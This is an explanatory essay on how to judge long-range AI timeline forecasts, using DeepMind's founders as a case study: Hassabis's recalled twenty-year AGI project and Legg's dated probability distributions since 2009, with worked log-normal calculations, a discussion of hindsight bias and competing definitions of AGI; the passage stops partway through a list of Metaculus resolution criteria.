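# Track records of AI timeline predictions: how to judge a long-range forecast

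## What a timeline prediction says and why its record matters

An AI timeline prediction is a statement about when some AI capability will arrive. Most of the well-known ones concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. Researchers have made such predictions since the field began in the 1950s, with dates ranging from a few years to a century or more ahead. Governments, research funders and AI companies plan around these dates, so it matters whether forecasters tend to be right. This is hard to judge, mainly because few recent long-range predictions have reached their dates.

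DeepMind, the AI company that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded in London in 2010, is a useful test case. Google later bought it, and Hassabis ran it until August 2026, when he became its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet (Nolan 2026, in Fortune). In the early 2024 podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him when he expected AGI. Hassabis would not give a number, but he recalled that in 2010 the founders "thought of it as a 20-year project". He believed they were on track, which struck him as remarkable because twenty-year projects usually stay twenty years away. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that he made the same claim on another podcast in April 2026, this time crediting the estimate to Legg.

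The twenty-year forecast runs out around 2030. Until then, anyone at DeepMind who calls the project on track is making a second forecast, that the first one will come true. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Legg himself thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived. The claim to be on track therefore doesn't yet show that DeepMind's forecasters correctly predicted the arrival of AGI two decades ahead, when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, so it isn't a reason to believe what they say about the next few years.

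The claim also fits a rather wide range of dates. In the same answer to Patel, Hassabis said he would not be surprised by AGI-like systems within the next decade, which allows for arrival as late as 2034. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, which would mean late 2028 to late 2029. If "on track" can cover both forecasts, only a very large delay would prove it wrong.

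### Dates, ranges and probabilities

A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. Suppose someone asks a forecaster in 2026 when a machine will first run a restaurant kitchen unaided. To keep the arithmetic short, let's say she considers only seven possible years.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5% | 5% |
| 2030 | 30% | 35% |
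| 2035 | 20% | 55% |
| 2040 | 15% | 70% |
| 2050 | 15% | 85% |
| 2070 | 10% | 95% |
| 2100 | 5% | 100% |

The table is a probability distribution. Its mode, the most likely date, is 2030. Its median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2035, where the running total passes 50%. Its mean, found by multiplying each year by its chance and adding the results, is about 2043. She could also give a credible interval, a range of dates with a stated probability of including the arrival date. Her 90% interval runs from 2030 to 2070, leaving a 5% chance of an earlier date and a 5% chance of a later one.

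The mean is so late because some of her scenarios put the machine's arrival very far in the future, and none can put it before today. Moving the last 5% of the probability from 2100 to 2300 would make the mean ten years later without changing the mode or median. If she thought the machine might never arrive, the mean would have no finite value, but the median would still be a date as long as she gave "never" less than half the probability.

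One forecaster could honestly answer "2030", "2035", "2043" or "2030 to 2070" without changing her beliefs. A journalist who prints only "2030" is reporting the mode. The forecaster will then look exactly right if the machine arrives in 2030, even though she thought it 65% likely to come later. If it arrives in 2050, she will look twenty years off, even though that year is well within her range.

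Real predictions have this problem. When Patel described Legg's view to Hassabis, he gave 2028 as Legg's modal outcome and then added that it was maybe his median. In a distribution like the one above, the mode and the median are different years. Hassabis's own statements are vaguer. In a talk at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he put AGI at about 2030 "plus or minus a year" (the automated transcript garbles the year as "20, 30"), but he gave no probability for that interval. It would be a very bold forecast as a 90% interval and a much milder one as a 50% interval. In the April podcast, of which the site Versolexis hosts an unofficial transcript, he said that he had a probability distribution over the timings, but he shared only that there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. One listener could take that to mean 60% and another 90%.

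### Forecast, target, plan and pitch

A second difficulty is that people use "prediction" for several different kinds of statement. A forecast is what someone expects to happen. A target is what someone is trying to achieve, and they may well set it earlier than they expect to reach it, to motivate people. A plan is a series of steps, which can't be late if it has no dates. A pitch is what a founder tells investors to raise money. If the date passes and nothing has happened, a forecaster who was sure of it was wrong, but a manager who missed a target may still have chosen a sensible one.

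DeepMind's early statements include a plan, a pitch and a forecast. As Hassabis retold it at Stanford, the plan was to solve intelligence, by which he meant build AGI, and then use it to solve everything else. He gave no date in that telling. The founders also pitched this as their business plan to British venture capitalists, who were mostly confused. On the April podcast, Hassabis said the founders had extrapolated growth in computing power and progress in algorithms to reach a forecast of around twenty years.

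The phrase "20-year project" could belong to any of these. A founder who uses it may be reporting when he expected to finish, or only how long he was prepared to keep going. Some of what Hassabis said at Stanford supports the second reading. He recalled months in which DeepMind's program could not win a single point at the video game Pong, while the company's couple of million dollars ran down and he wondered whether they had started ten or even twenty years too early. He also said that they had planned for success even though it seemed very improbable, though he may have meant improbable to outsiders. Still, a person can give twenty years to a project without thinking it more likely than not to work, so it would be a mistake to treat the project's length as a confident forecast in hindsight. An extrapolation that ends in a date is a forecast, so Legg's published numbers are better evidence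 than the phrase.

One statement often serves several of these purposes because the same person is responsible for all of them. The head of an AI company chooses its direction, recruits its staff and raises its money, and journalists ask the same person for dates. That person has reason to avoid both a date forty years away, which would make it hard to raise money, and a date two years away, which would soon become embarrassing. At Stanford, Hassabis complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" and suggested that raising money might be among their motives. In an interview that CMSWire published, he objected to people turning AGI into a marketing term. The same suspicion applies to him, since he is a senior figure at a company that sells AI. His dates may still be right, but a date somebody wrote down before there was anything to sell deserves more weight as a record of sincere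 belief. Legg's first dated probabilities, from 2009, have that advantage.

There is a further complication that weather forecasters do not face. The people who predict AGI can hurry it along or hold it back. Hassabis said at Stanford that, given a magic wand, he would have had researchers build AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that it might then have come ten years later. What happened instead, on his account, is that chatbots turned the research into a commercial race. If he is even roughly right about the ten years, the arrival date depends heavily on what a handful of companies choose to do, his own among them, and a forecast from inside one of those companies is partly a statement of intent. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count this feedback, in which forecasts shape the thing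 they predict, among the limitations of current methods. (Their report, for the American policy research organisation RAND, is itself a curiosity: language models drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

### Why one prediction cannot show calibration

People usually judge a forecaster who gives probabilities by her calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, and overconfident if it rains on only half of them. Judging calibration requires many cases, and a long-range AI forecaster usually has only one case.

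It takes many predictions to tell a reliable forecaster from an overconfident one. Suppose two forecasters often say "90%", but the events they say it about happen 90% of the time for the first and only 60% for the second. A single prediction does little to distinguish them, because they will often both be right. After twenty separate predictions, the first should have about eighteen successes and the second about twelve. The chance that the second gets eighteen or more by luck is less than one in 250.

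With a 50% forecast the problem is worse. In September 2026 Legg stood by an even chance of "minimal AGI", a lower bar than the full version, by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. If minimal AGI arrives by then, that is what a well-calibrated forecaster would see half the time. If it doesn't, that is what he would see the other half. Taken alone, neither result could count against him, and neither should earn him much credit. (His even odds do become informative when other people gave the same event 5%, but then the comparison is doing the work.)

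Repeating a prediction does not help either. Legg said in 2022 on the company's podcast, *DeepMind*, that he had always put the odds at about even for 2030 or so. All his statements to that effect will succeed or fail together, on one event, so collecting them would not produce a long record. Much the same is true of ten different predictions that all depend on computing power continuing to get cheaper. If it does, the forecaster may get all ten right for essentially one reason.

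A forecaster could in principle build a proper record of long-range predictions, but with twenty-year predictions this would take several careers. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts (those with known outcomes) among the field's main weaknesses. Judging a twenty-year prediction therefore requires indirect evidence, such as the forecaster's reasoning, how things stood partway through, and how other people did on similar questions.

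### Who needs to know

Sarma and colleagues write mainly for American executive agencies, Congress and the national security community. These bodies must decide whether to write contingency plans for AGI in the next few years, and what evidence should make them revise those plans. The report's example of such evidence is an AI system that can complete several-week software projects on its own. Public funders such as the National Science Foundation, along with private philanthropists, must decide which forecasting methods and which tests of AI systems to pay for. Sarma and colleagues also think academic researchers should stress-test influential forecasting models. Researchers can use a record of past hits and misses to do this.

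Some of these decisions do not depend on dates. Sarma and colleagues think investment in innovation should continue whatever the timeline, and that workforce policy can respond to job losses as they appear. They also advise planners against debating precise probabilities. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one unlikely, and argue that AGI forecasts should likewise be used as a source of scenarios worth preparing for. On this view, a forecaster's record matters less than it might seem.

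This seems right when preparation is cheap, but when it is expensive, a budget has to be divided between a three-year scenario and a thirty-year one, which seems hard to do without some opinion about which is likelier. The report partly concedes this when it notes that credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years, and that if they are correct, much of the preparation it recommends would have to happen far faster. A government deciding whether to hurry therefore has to decide how far to trust those leaders' dates, and their earlier predictions are among the few things it can check.

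Checking a timeline prediction starts with finding its original wording, in a document of the time if one survives. The next step is to settle what would count as success, ideally before knowing the answer. If the deadline is still ahead, the check also covers how much of the predicted progress has happened so far. The last step is to compare the prediction with forecasts from surveys and tournaments, and with other organisations' dated predictions, including those no longer discussed. All of this has to come before judging how much a prediction that comes true on time should raise confidence in the next one.

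## Recovering what was predicted: DeepMind's twenty-year project

The best starting point for recovering an old prediction is the earliest dated text, because its writer could not have known how things would turn out. The exact wording matters, as do the speaker, the audience and any conditions. "AGI by 2030" and "AGI by 2030 unless there is a major war" are different forecasts, since a war that delayed AGI past 2030 would make the first wrong and leave the second untested. The forecaster's later accounts of the prediction belong in a separate category because they are memories, though they may be accurate.

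Hassabis's twenty-year forecast for DeepMind comes from his recollections in 2024 and 2026, whereas Legg put his probabilities in writing, the first of them before the company was founded.

### The missing business plan

The obvious source is the business plan that the founders took to investors in 2010, but no version that gives a date for AGI appears to be public. Several later descriptions of the plan and the pitch cover what the founders wanted to build, but they contain no date either.

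There is good evidence that Hassabis aimed to build AGI. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019) describes a talk he gave beside San Francisco Bay in August 2010. Hassabis began to say that he would discuss different approaches to building something, stalled, and then finished the sentence with "AGI". He was therefore naming AGI as his goal in front of an audience at about the time he was raising money, but stating that goal did not amount to predicting when he would reach it.

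Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), described the pitch in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. In his account, Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at a San Francisco conference of AI enthusiasts in 2010 and got his attention by talking about the bishop and the knight in chess. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, heard the pitch and invested two million dollars for half of the company. Mallaby added that nobody else was crazy enough to invest when the first AI product was "clearly more than a decade away". That timeline is Mallaby's own judgement, made long after ChatGPT came out in 2022, and wasn't part of the pitch.

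Thiel's later behaviour doesn't point to a schedule either. According to *Book review*, an online review of Mallaby's biography, Thiel invested partly because DeepMind was so contrarian, and by late 2012 he had given up on investing more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby got the impression that when people asked Hassabis what the product was, he would say he was working on the biggest invention in the history of humanity, an answer that gives investors no deadline to hold him to.

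DeepMind's company filings don't mention the forecast, but they help date the start of the project. The first accounts cover the period from 23 September 2010, and twenty years from then ends in September 2030. These accounts also show that the company was formerly called Friars 2022 Limited. The 2022 is almost certainly a serial number of the kind law firms give to companies that they register in bulk and sell on, not a predicted year. The next few accounts are in the abbreviated form that small British companies could file, and contain only a balance sheet and some notes.

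The only evidence for the twenty-year prediction is therefore Hassabis's own account. In the April 2026 podcast, which Versolexis transcribes, the interviewer Harry Stebbings asked him whether AGI was closer than he had thought it would be. "Not really," Hassabis replied, and he went on to talk about Legg's blog posts, which he said were still on the internet for people to check. In his account, Legg wrote the posts, but "we" extrapolated computing power and algorithms, and "we" predicted around twenty years. The founders may well have done such calculations together, but any calculations do not seem to be public, so an outsider can check only the blog posts.

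### Why memory is a poor substitute

Hassabis may be honest and still misremember what he predicted. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think they had expected it all along, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated hindsight bias in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975). Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, they asked the same students to recall their estimates as exactly as they could and to say which events they thought had happened. For events they believed had happened, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The effect was stronger among students who answered after several months than among those who answered after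 two weeks.

The students had nothing to gain from misremembering. Hassabis speaks for a company, and the gap in his case is fourteen to sixteen years.

Hindsight bias could affect Hassabis's memory even though AGI has not arrived, because he now has a firm opinion about when it will. As McDowell recorded, in mid-2026 he expected AGI in about 2030. If his memory of 2010 has drifted, it has probably drifted towards that date, and "around 20 years from when we started out" matches it exactly. The dates Legg wrote down at the time range from 2025 to 2028, fifteen to eighteen years after DeepMind's founding. Hindsight bias could explain the difference, but so could rounding, just as easily, since people say "twenty years" when they mean seventeen, or a more cautious estimate that the founders reached together. I don't think the surviving evidence can show which explanation is right, but the discrepancy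 is small.

In favor of Hassabis's account, he does remember being wrong about some things. He told Patel in 2024 that five or more years earlier he would have said AI might need another algorithmic breakthrough before it could form abstract concepts, and that large models had learned them anyway. If he had simply revised his memories to fit events, he would have forgotten that. His account of the twenty years deserves some credit, but much less than a written record from 2010 would.

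### Legg's dated statements

The earliest text with Legg's probabilities is *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a December 2009 blog post containing his annual review of his own predictions. He was then working with neuroscientists at the Gatsby Unit of University College London. He wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and he also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened. This time he had tried to be more systematic. His mode was still about 2025, but his mean was 2028 because of the probability he gave to the years between 2030 and 2040. His "90% credibility region" was 2018 to 2036.

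He restated the prediction many times afterwards, though not always in the same form.

| Date | What Legg said | Where |
|---|---|---|
| From about 1999 | Roughly human-level AGI in 2025 | His own recollection, in 2009 |
| December 2009 | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% region 2018 to 2036 | His blog |
| Late 2010 | Log-normal distribution with mode 2025 and mean 2028; consistent since 1999 | His blog |
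| 2011 | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050, given no wars or disasters and favourable political and economic development | Written interview about AI risk |
| 31 December 2011 | Unchanged: log-normal with mode 2025 and mean 2028, if "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war" | His blog |
| 2022 | About even odds for 2030 or so | DeepMind's podcast |
| 2023 | 50% by 2028 | Interview with Patel |
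| December 2025 | 50% by 2028, a prediction he said he had held publicly since 2009 | Public statement about AGI timelines |
| September 2026 | Even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 | Newspaper interview |

Legg's forecasts carry different conditions. In 2009 he attached none to his numbers. The 2011 interviewer asked for probabilities assuming that nothing went badly wrong in the world, which should make the dates somewhat earlier than in an unconditional forecast. Legg's own proviso at the end of that year was weaker, excluding only events on the scale of a nuclear war. The forecasts also use several terms for what he was predicting, from "roughly human level AGI" to "minimal AGI", and it is far from clear that they all refer to the same kind of machine.

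*Shane Legg*, a page in an index to the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Legg making an even looser prediction around 2022: "maybe we will have an AGI in a decade". Taken literally, that means around 2032, but "maybe" could mean almost any probability, so the remark neither supports nor contradicts his other numbers. People make vague remarks like this in conversation, which is one reason to prefer their written predictions.

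The record of the 2009 prediction survives partly because readers preserved it. David McFadzean drew a graph of Legg's distribution, and when the link later broke, Tim Tyler posted a copy he had saved. A third reader, the writer Gwern Branwen, logged one of Legg's side predictions, about the speed of supercomputers, on a public forecast-tracking site, and his website now hosts a copy of the whole post. Many other forecasts from 2009 had no such readers, and nobody can check them now.

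### Before 2009

The only evidence for the years before 2009 is Legg's later recollections, which differ slightly. On his blog he dated the prediction to 1999. In the 2023 interview he said he had formed his beliefs around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who argued that computing power would keep growing exponentially and that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. The book came out in 1999, so either date is possible.

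A difference of two years hardly matters for a forecast about 2025, but it shows how a story changes as people retell it. *Lessons from Shane Legg*, a web summary of his interviews, says he arrived at "his 2028 estimate" around 2001 by working out when computers would have enough power to match the brain. But in 2009 he remembered the date he had held all those years as 2025. The year 2028 first appears in his blog post of December 2009, as the mean of his new distribution. Someone has combined the newer date with the older origin, which makes it sound as if the forecast has not changed for a quarter of a century.

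Kurzweil's influence also means that agreement between forecasters may deserve less weight. If Legg took the basic argument from Kurzweil's book, then Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028 are not independent estimates. Tyler commented under the 2009 post that his own estimate, dated October 2008, agreed with Legg's to the year. His estimate may not be independent either, since he too belonged to the small circle of people who were thinking about exponential growth in computing and its consequences. Legg did question some of Kurzweil's claims. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he wrote that he had always been a bit sceptical that computing power grew at a double exponential rate, meaning that the growth rate itself was growing. After compiling his own data he thought there was some evidence for it, but he doubted that it would last much longer.

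Hassabis told Patel that Legg always thought in terms of compute curves and rough comparisons with the brain, and in 2026 Hassabis described the founders' forecast as an extrapolation of computing power and algorithmic progress. Legg's 2009 post contains both elements. He graphed the fastest supercomputers over fifty years, extended the trend, and concluded that computing power was unlikely to be what held AGI back. He thought the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, which he judged from what he had learnt about the brain and a guess about the next ten years of machine learning.

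The method is roughly as Hassabis remembers it, but "extrapolation" makes it sound more mechanical than it was. The post contains no calculation that leads from the graph to 2025. Legg already had that date. In 2009 he looked at new evidence, decided that it was compatible with what he already believed, and put a distribution around the date. There is nothing wrong with this, and most forecasters probably do it. But the probabilities therefore reflected Legg's judgement, and another person with the same graph could have written down quite different ones.

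It is tempting to add that in 2009 Legg had no reason to shade his judgement. That is mostly right. He said in the comments that most AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers, for fear that other academics would label them cranks, so an early date was hardly a way to advance a university career. He was not wholly without a stake, though. In another post of 2009 he argued that someone should set up a sort of venture capital company for AGI, which would back several promising teams and drop the ones that made no progress. He was already thinking about how to pay for this research, and early dates help with that. (The proposal is also a useful corrective to tidy founding stories, since DeepMind became a single laboratory and not a fund that backed several.)

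### The argument about the interval

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term future of AI, was the first reader to comment on the 2009 post. He objected to the 90%, the number most open to challenge, and put three exclamation marks after it. He did not dispute 2025 or 2028. He argued that most people as clever as Legg, and as knowledgeable about AI and neuroscience, would probably not give predictions clustered in the same period. If so, Legg could put 90% on 2018 to 2036 only if he had a good explanation of why they had all come to different conclusions.

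This is a good objection. Suppose a well-informed person gives only a 40% chance to AGI arriving in those nineteen years, and Legg cannot say what mistake this person has made. Then Legg should take seriously the possibility that he is the one who is mistaken. One simple way is to give each view equal weight, which lowers his 90% to 65%. He can keep his best guess as long as he admits that AGI could arrive further from it than he thought.

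Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about how it might help in designing AGI, and thought about exponential growth in computing power. The few he had asked had roughly similar estimates. He conceded that selection bias was quite likely, both in whom he asked and in who bothered to study all these things.

That concession matters a good deal, because people who believe that AGI is coming soon are much more likely to spend their time on that combination of subjects. Their agreement about dates is therefore partly a result of how they came to be in the group.

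Shulman then named a dissenter, Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who he thought had very strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience. He said Tenenbaum disagreed very strongly with the estimates, especially the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. Legg thought Tenenbaum approached the problem from cognitive science, which he considered unlikely to help much with AGI, while the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience. When Shulman asked Legg how much exposure he had had to cognitive science, he said not a lot, but that the papers people had sent him seemed shaky and speculative, almost like philosophy.

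Legg gave the kind of explanation Shulman had asked for when he said that the dissenters were looking in the wrong place, and he may have been right. But he had dismissed a whole field based on a few papers, which seems to me a weak basis for 90% confidence about a nineteen-year period that was still eight years away. Shulman had the better argument about the width of the interval.

### Two versions of one prediction

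In the 2011 interview, Legg gave a much wider distribution than on his blog. He said that the blog version was log-normal, so both distributions can be reconstructed in full to show how much they differ in width.

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. It is a natural choice for arrival dates, since a waiting time cannot be negative but may turn out to be very long. Two numbers determine it completely. One is the median wait, M. The other is the spread, s, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. The mode and the mean then follow:

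mode = M × exp(−s²)

mean = M × exp(s²/2)

Dividing the second by the first removes M and leaves

mean/mode = exp(1.5 s²).

Legg wrote at the end of December 2009, so let's count from January 2010 and place each date in the middle of its year. His mode of 2025 is a wait of 15.5 years, and his mean of 2028 is a wait of 18.5 years. The ratio of mean to mode is 1.194, and its natural logarithm is 0.177. Dividing by 1.5 gives s² = 0.118, so s is about 0.34. The median wait is 15.5 × exp(0.118), or 17.4 years, which ends in the middle of 2027.

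Dividing and multiplying the median by exp(1.645 × 0.34), or about 1.76, gives a 90% interval with 5% of the probability at each end. The interval runs from 9.9 to 30.7 years, or roughly from 2020 to 2040.

This does not match the 2018 to 2036 that Legg gave, and at first sight it looks as though he made a mistake. There is a kinder explanation. A forecaster can also choose the 90% interval that is as short as possible, which for a lopsided distribution lies further to the left. For this curve the shortest interval runs from the middle of 2018 to early 2038. If we read Legg's range as the start of 2018 to the end of 2036, the curve puts about 89% of the probability inside it. So his numbers are consistent with each other after all, as long as nobody takes 2036 to be the date by which he was 95% sure. On this curve there is about a 10% chance of AGI arriving after 2036 and only a 1% chance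 of its arriving before 2018. (Online commentators in early 2011 took Legg's view to be a 95% chance by 2045. The curve gives about 98%.)

In the interview, Legg gave 10%, 50% and 90% dates instead of a mode and mean, so the spread has to be calculated differently. Counting from the middle of 2011, those dates are waits of 7, 17 and 39 years. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the 10% and 90% waits lie 1.28 × s below and above the logarithm of the median. The lower half gives s = ln(17/7)/1.28, or 0.69, and the upper half gives s = ln(39/17)/1.28, or 0.65, for an average of 0.67. Counting from January 2010 lowers the average to 0.61, but either figure is close to twice the spread in the blog version.

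| | Blog, December 2009 | Interview, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, s | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Median | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 90% interval, 5% at each end | 2020 to 2040 | 2017 to 2063 |
| Chance by mid-2018 | 2% | 10% |
| Chance by mid-2028 | 57% | 50% |
| Chance by mid-2050 | 99% | 90% |

The two versions nearly agree about the middle of the distribution but differ widely at the extremes. For a bet in 2011 that AGI would not arrive until after the middle of 2050, Legg's fair odds would have been 9 to 1 against on the interview's numbers and about 140 to 1 against on the blog's. If a person considers both odds fair, someone else can take opposite sides of the two bets and make money from him whether or not AGI arrives by then.

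It is not clear why the numbers differ. Legg may have accepted Shulman's point, though he did not say so. The interviewer also asked directly for the 10% and 90% dates, which can prompt people to think harder about extreme cases than choosing a mode and a mean does. Or Legg may simply have typed three round-looking dates into an email. On the last day of 2011, after the interview, he went back to the narrower version and described it as unchanged. He probably thought of the two as the same prediction, since both have 2028 near the centre. But a critic scoring him on a late arrival, say in 2045, would get very different results from the two versions.

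### What "unchanged" means

In December 2025, Legg said he had publicly held the same prediction since 2009, a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. This is fair as a short description. In 2009, when very few people would have made a similar prediction, his distribution was centred in the late 2020s, and it still is.

It is less accurate as a record. His mean in 2009 was 2028, and the distribution he described then implies a 57% chance by the middle of that year. ("By 2028" could also mean by the start of the year, which gives 54%, or by the end, which gives 60%.) He seems to have first explicitly given 50% by 2028 in the 2011 interview, with a much wider distribution around it. Press coverage of his 2023 interview traced the fifty-fifty forecast to his blog post of December 2011, but that post repeats the mode of 2025 and the mean of 2028 and doesn't mention 50%. These differences are too small to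 matter in conversation, but they matter when someone wants to score the forecast as a single, fixed prediction.

The word "unchanged" has a more serious problem. A forecast of this kind spreads its probability over many years, and some of those years have passed. On the 2009 curve, AGI had a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028, which puts 20 percentage points on 2026 to 2028. AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025, so someone who had learnt nothing else in the meantime would have to discard the 40% and scale the remaining 60% up to 100%. The chance of AGI arriving from 2026 to 2028 would then be 20 out of 60, or 33%. The same calculation on the interview's wider curve gives only 19%.

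To still say 50% in December 2025, Legg must therefore have become more optimistic than his old distribution implied. The change was slight in late 2023, when the 2009 curve would have given about 46%, but considerable two years later. He may have had excellent reasons for it, given how much AI had improved since 2009. But that makes the 50% of December 2025 a newer forecast based on newer evidence, so it shouldn't be credited as a forecast made sixteen years in advance.

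## Deciding what would count as success

In 2009 Legg predicted "roughly human level AGI", a phrase too vague to score as it stands. It leaves open whether the human is a typical adult or an expert, whether physical work counts, how often the machine has to succeed, and whether a single system has to do everything. Two careful judges could watch the same machine work in 2028 and reasonably disagree about whether Legg had been right.

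The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades, which is a good reason to settle the definition before arguing about the date. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Asking about the same definition in different ways moved the dates by ten to fifteen years. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, therefore goes too far when it attributes the spread in public timelines almost entirely to people confusing one threshold with another.

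Some forecasters give no definition at all. The 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade that a year later. Benaich grades his own predictions every autumn and sensibly requires every condition of a prediction to hold, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

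### Writing the rule late

Ideally, a forecaster publishes a prediction together with its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it came true. Legg published none in 2009, so whoever scores his prediction has to supply them, though his wording limits the choice. "Roughly" means that a machine slightly worse than people at a few things should not count as a failure, and "general" rules out a machine that is superb at chess but useless at everything else. Legg did not say that AGI would be cheap or that it would transform the economy, so a critic shouldn't add those conditions, and a supporter shouldn't ignore the word "general" just because a machine has done something amazing in mathematics.

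The scorer should write the rest of the criteria before looking at the evidence, which is hard in 2026 because anyone who follows the news has already seen some of it. The scorer can instead borrow criteria published before the outcome was known, or write criteria now for systems that do not exist yet. The second option is still possible for Legg's 2028 forecast and for DeepMind's twenty-year timeline, which ends in 2030.

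The people who apply the criteria should have no stake in the answer. That excludes employees and shareholders of AI companies, as well as anyone who has built a reputation on saying that AGI is far away. It would help if the judges didn't know whose forecast they were assessing. If several judges work separately and split evenly, the criteria are still too vague, and the scorer should say so when publishing the verdict. The scorer should also give the result under several definitions, so that readers can see how much it depends on the definition.

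Even with exact criteria, a question can come out "yes" or "no" on a technicality. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". One remedy is to write a strict definition but let people decide whether a system meets it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 survey that did this. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and their median was 2050. This avoids technicalities, but the panellists had to forecast one another's opinions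 as well as the technology.

### The rival standards

In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a Google DeepMind podcast episode from December 2025, Legg distinguished two levels of AGI. Minimal AGI can do at least the mental work that people can "typically" do. Full AGI can do everything that human minds can achieve, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Legg pointed out that the typical person isn't going to be a Mozart or an Einstein. When he says "AGI" without an adjective, he means the minimal kind.

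Legg also proposed a test for minimal AGI. Examiners give the AI a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know how well people typically do. It fails if it does worse than that on any of them. If it passes, a team spends a month or two, perhaps a little longer, looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot. The team may look inside the system as well as question it. If they still find nothing, Legg would say that AGI is here for most practical purposes.

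How strict this test is depends on what "typically" means. If the examiners set the pass mark for each task at the median human score, an ordinary person would fall below it on about half the tasks and fail the test. Legg presumably has a lower mark in mind, since he objected to any standard that many people would fail to meet, but someone has to choose the mark before anyone can run the test.

DeepMind researchers, Legg among them, had earlier published a finer scale. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rated AI systems by how well they perform and, separately, by how general they are. The performance levels are these:

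| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A program that beats every human at chess is superhuman but narrow. To be a "Competent AGI", a system has to reach the 50th percentile of people with the relevant skill on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. This is harder than Legg's minimal AGI because the comparison is with skilled people, but easier because the system can fail some tasks, whereas a single failure disqualifies it under Legg's test.

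In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind planned for AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They were deciding what to prepare for, so it made sense to choose AI powerful enough to be dangerous. But a reader of a DeepMind forecast about "AGI" can easily mistake one of these standards for the other.

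Hassabis's test, as Kanchwala describes it, is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The cut-off makes the test easier than it sounds, because the training data might include some of Einstein's best ideas. He had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in 1907, and by 1911 he had used it to predict that gravity bends light. Passing would still be astonishing. Almost every human would fail this test, so an AI that failed it could still be a minimal AGI.

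DeepMind could meet its twenty-year forecast by Legg's definition of AGI but miss it by Hassabis's, which requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, after DeepMind's twenty years are up.

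Outside the companies, one of the best-known definitions belongs to a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about when the first general AI system will appear. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, reproduces the criteria. A single system has to be able to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation by text, image and audio in which the judges do their best to unmask the machine
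- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions, given a suitable robot body
- answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues
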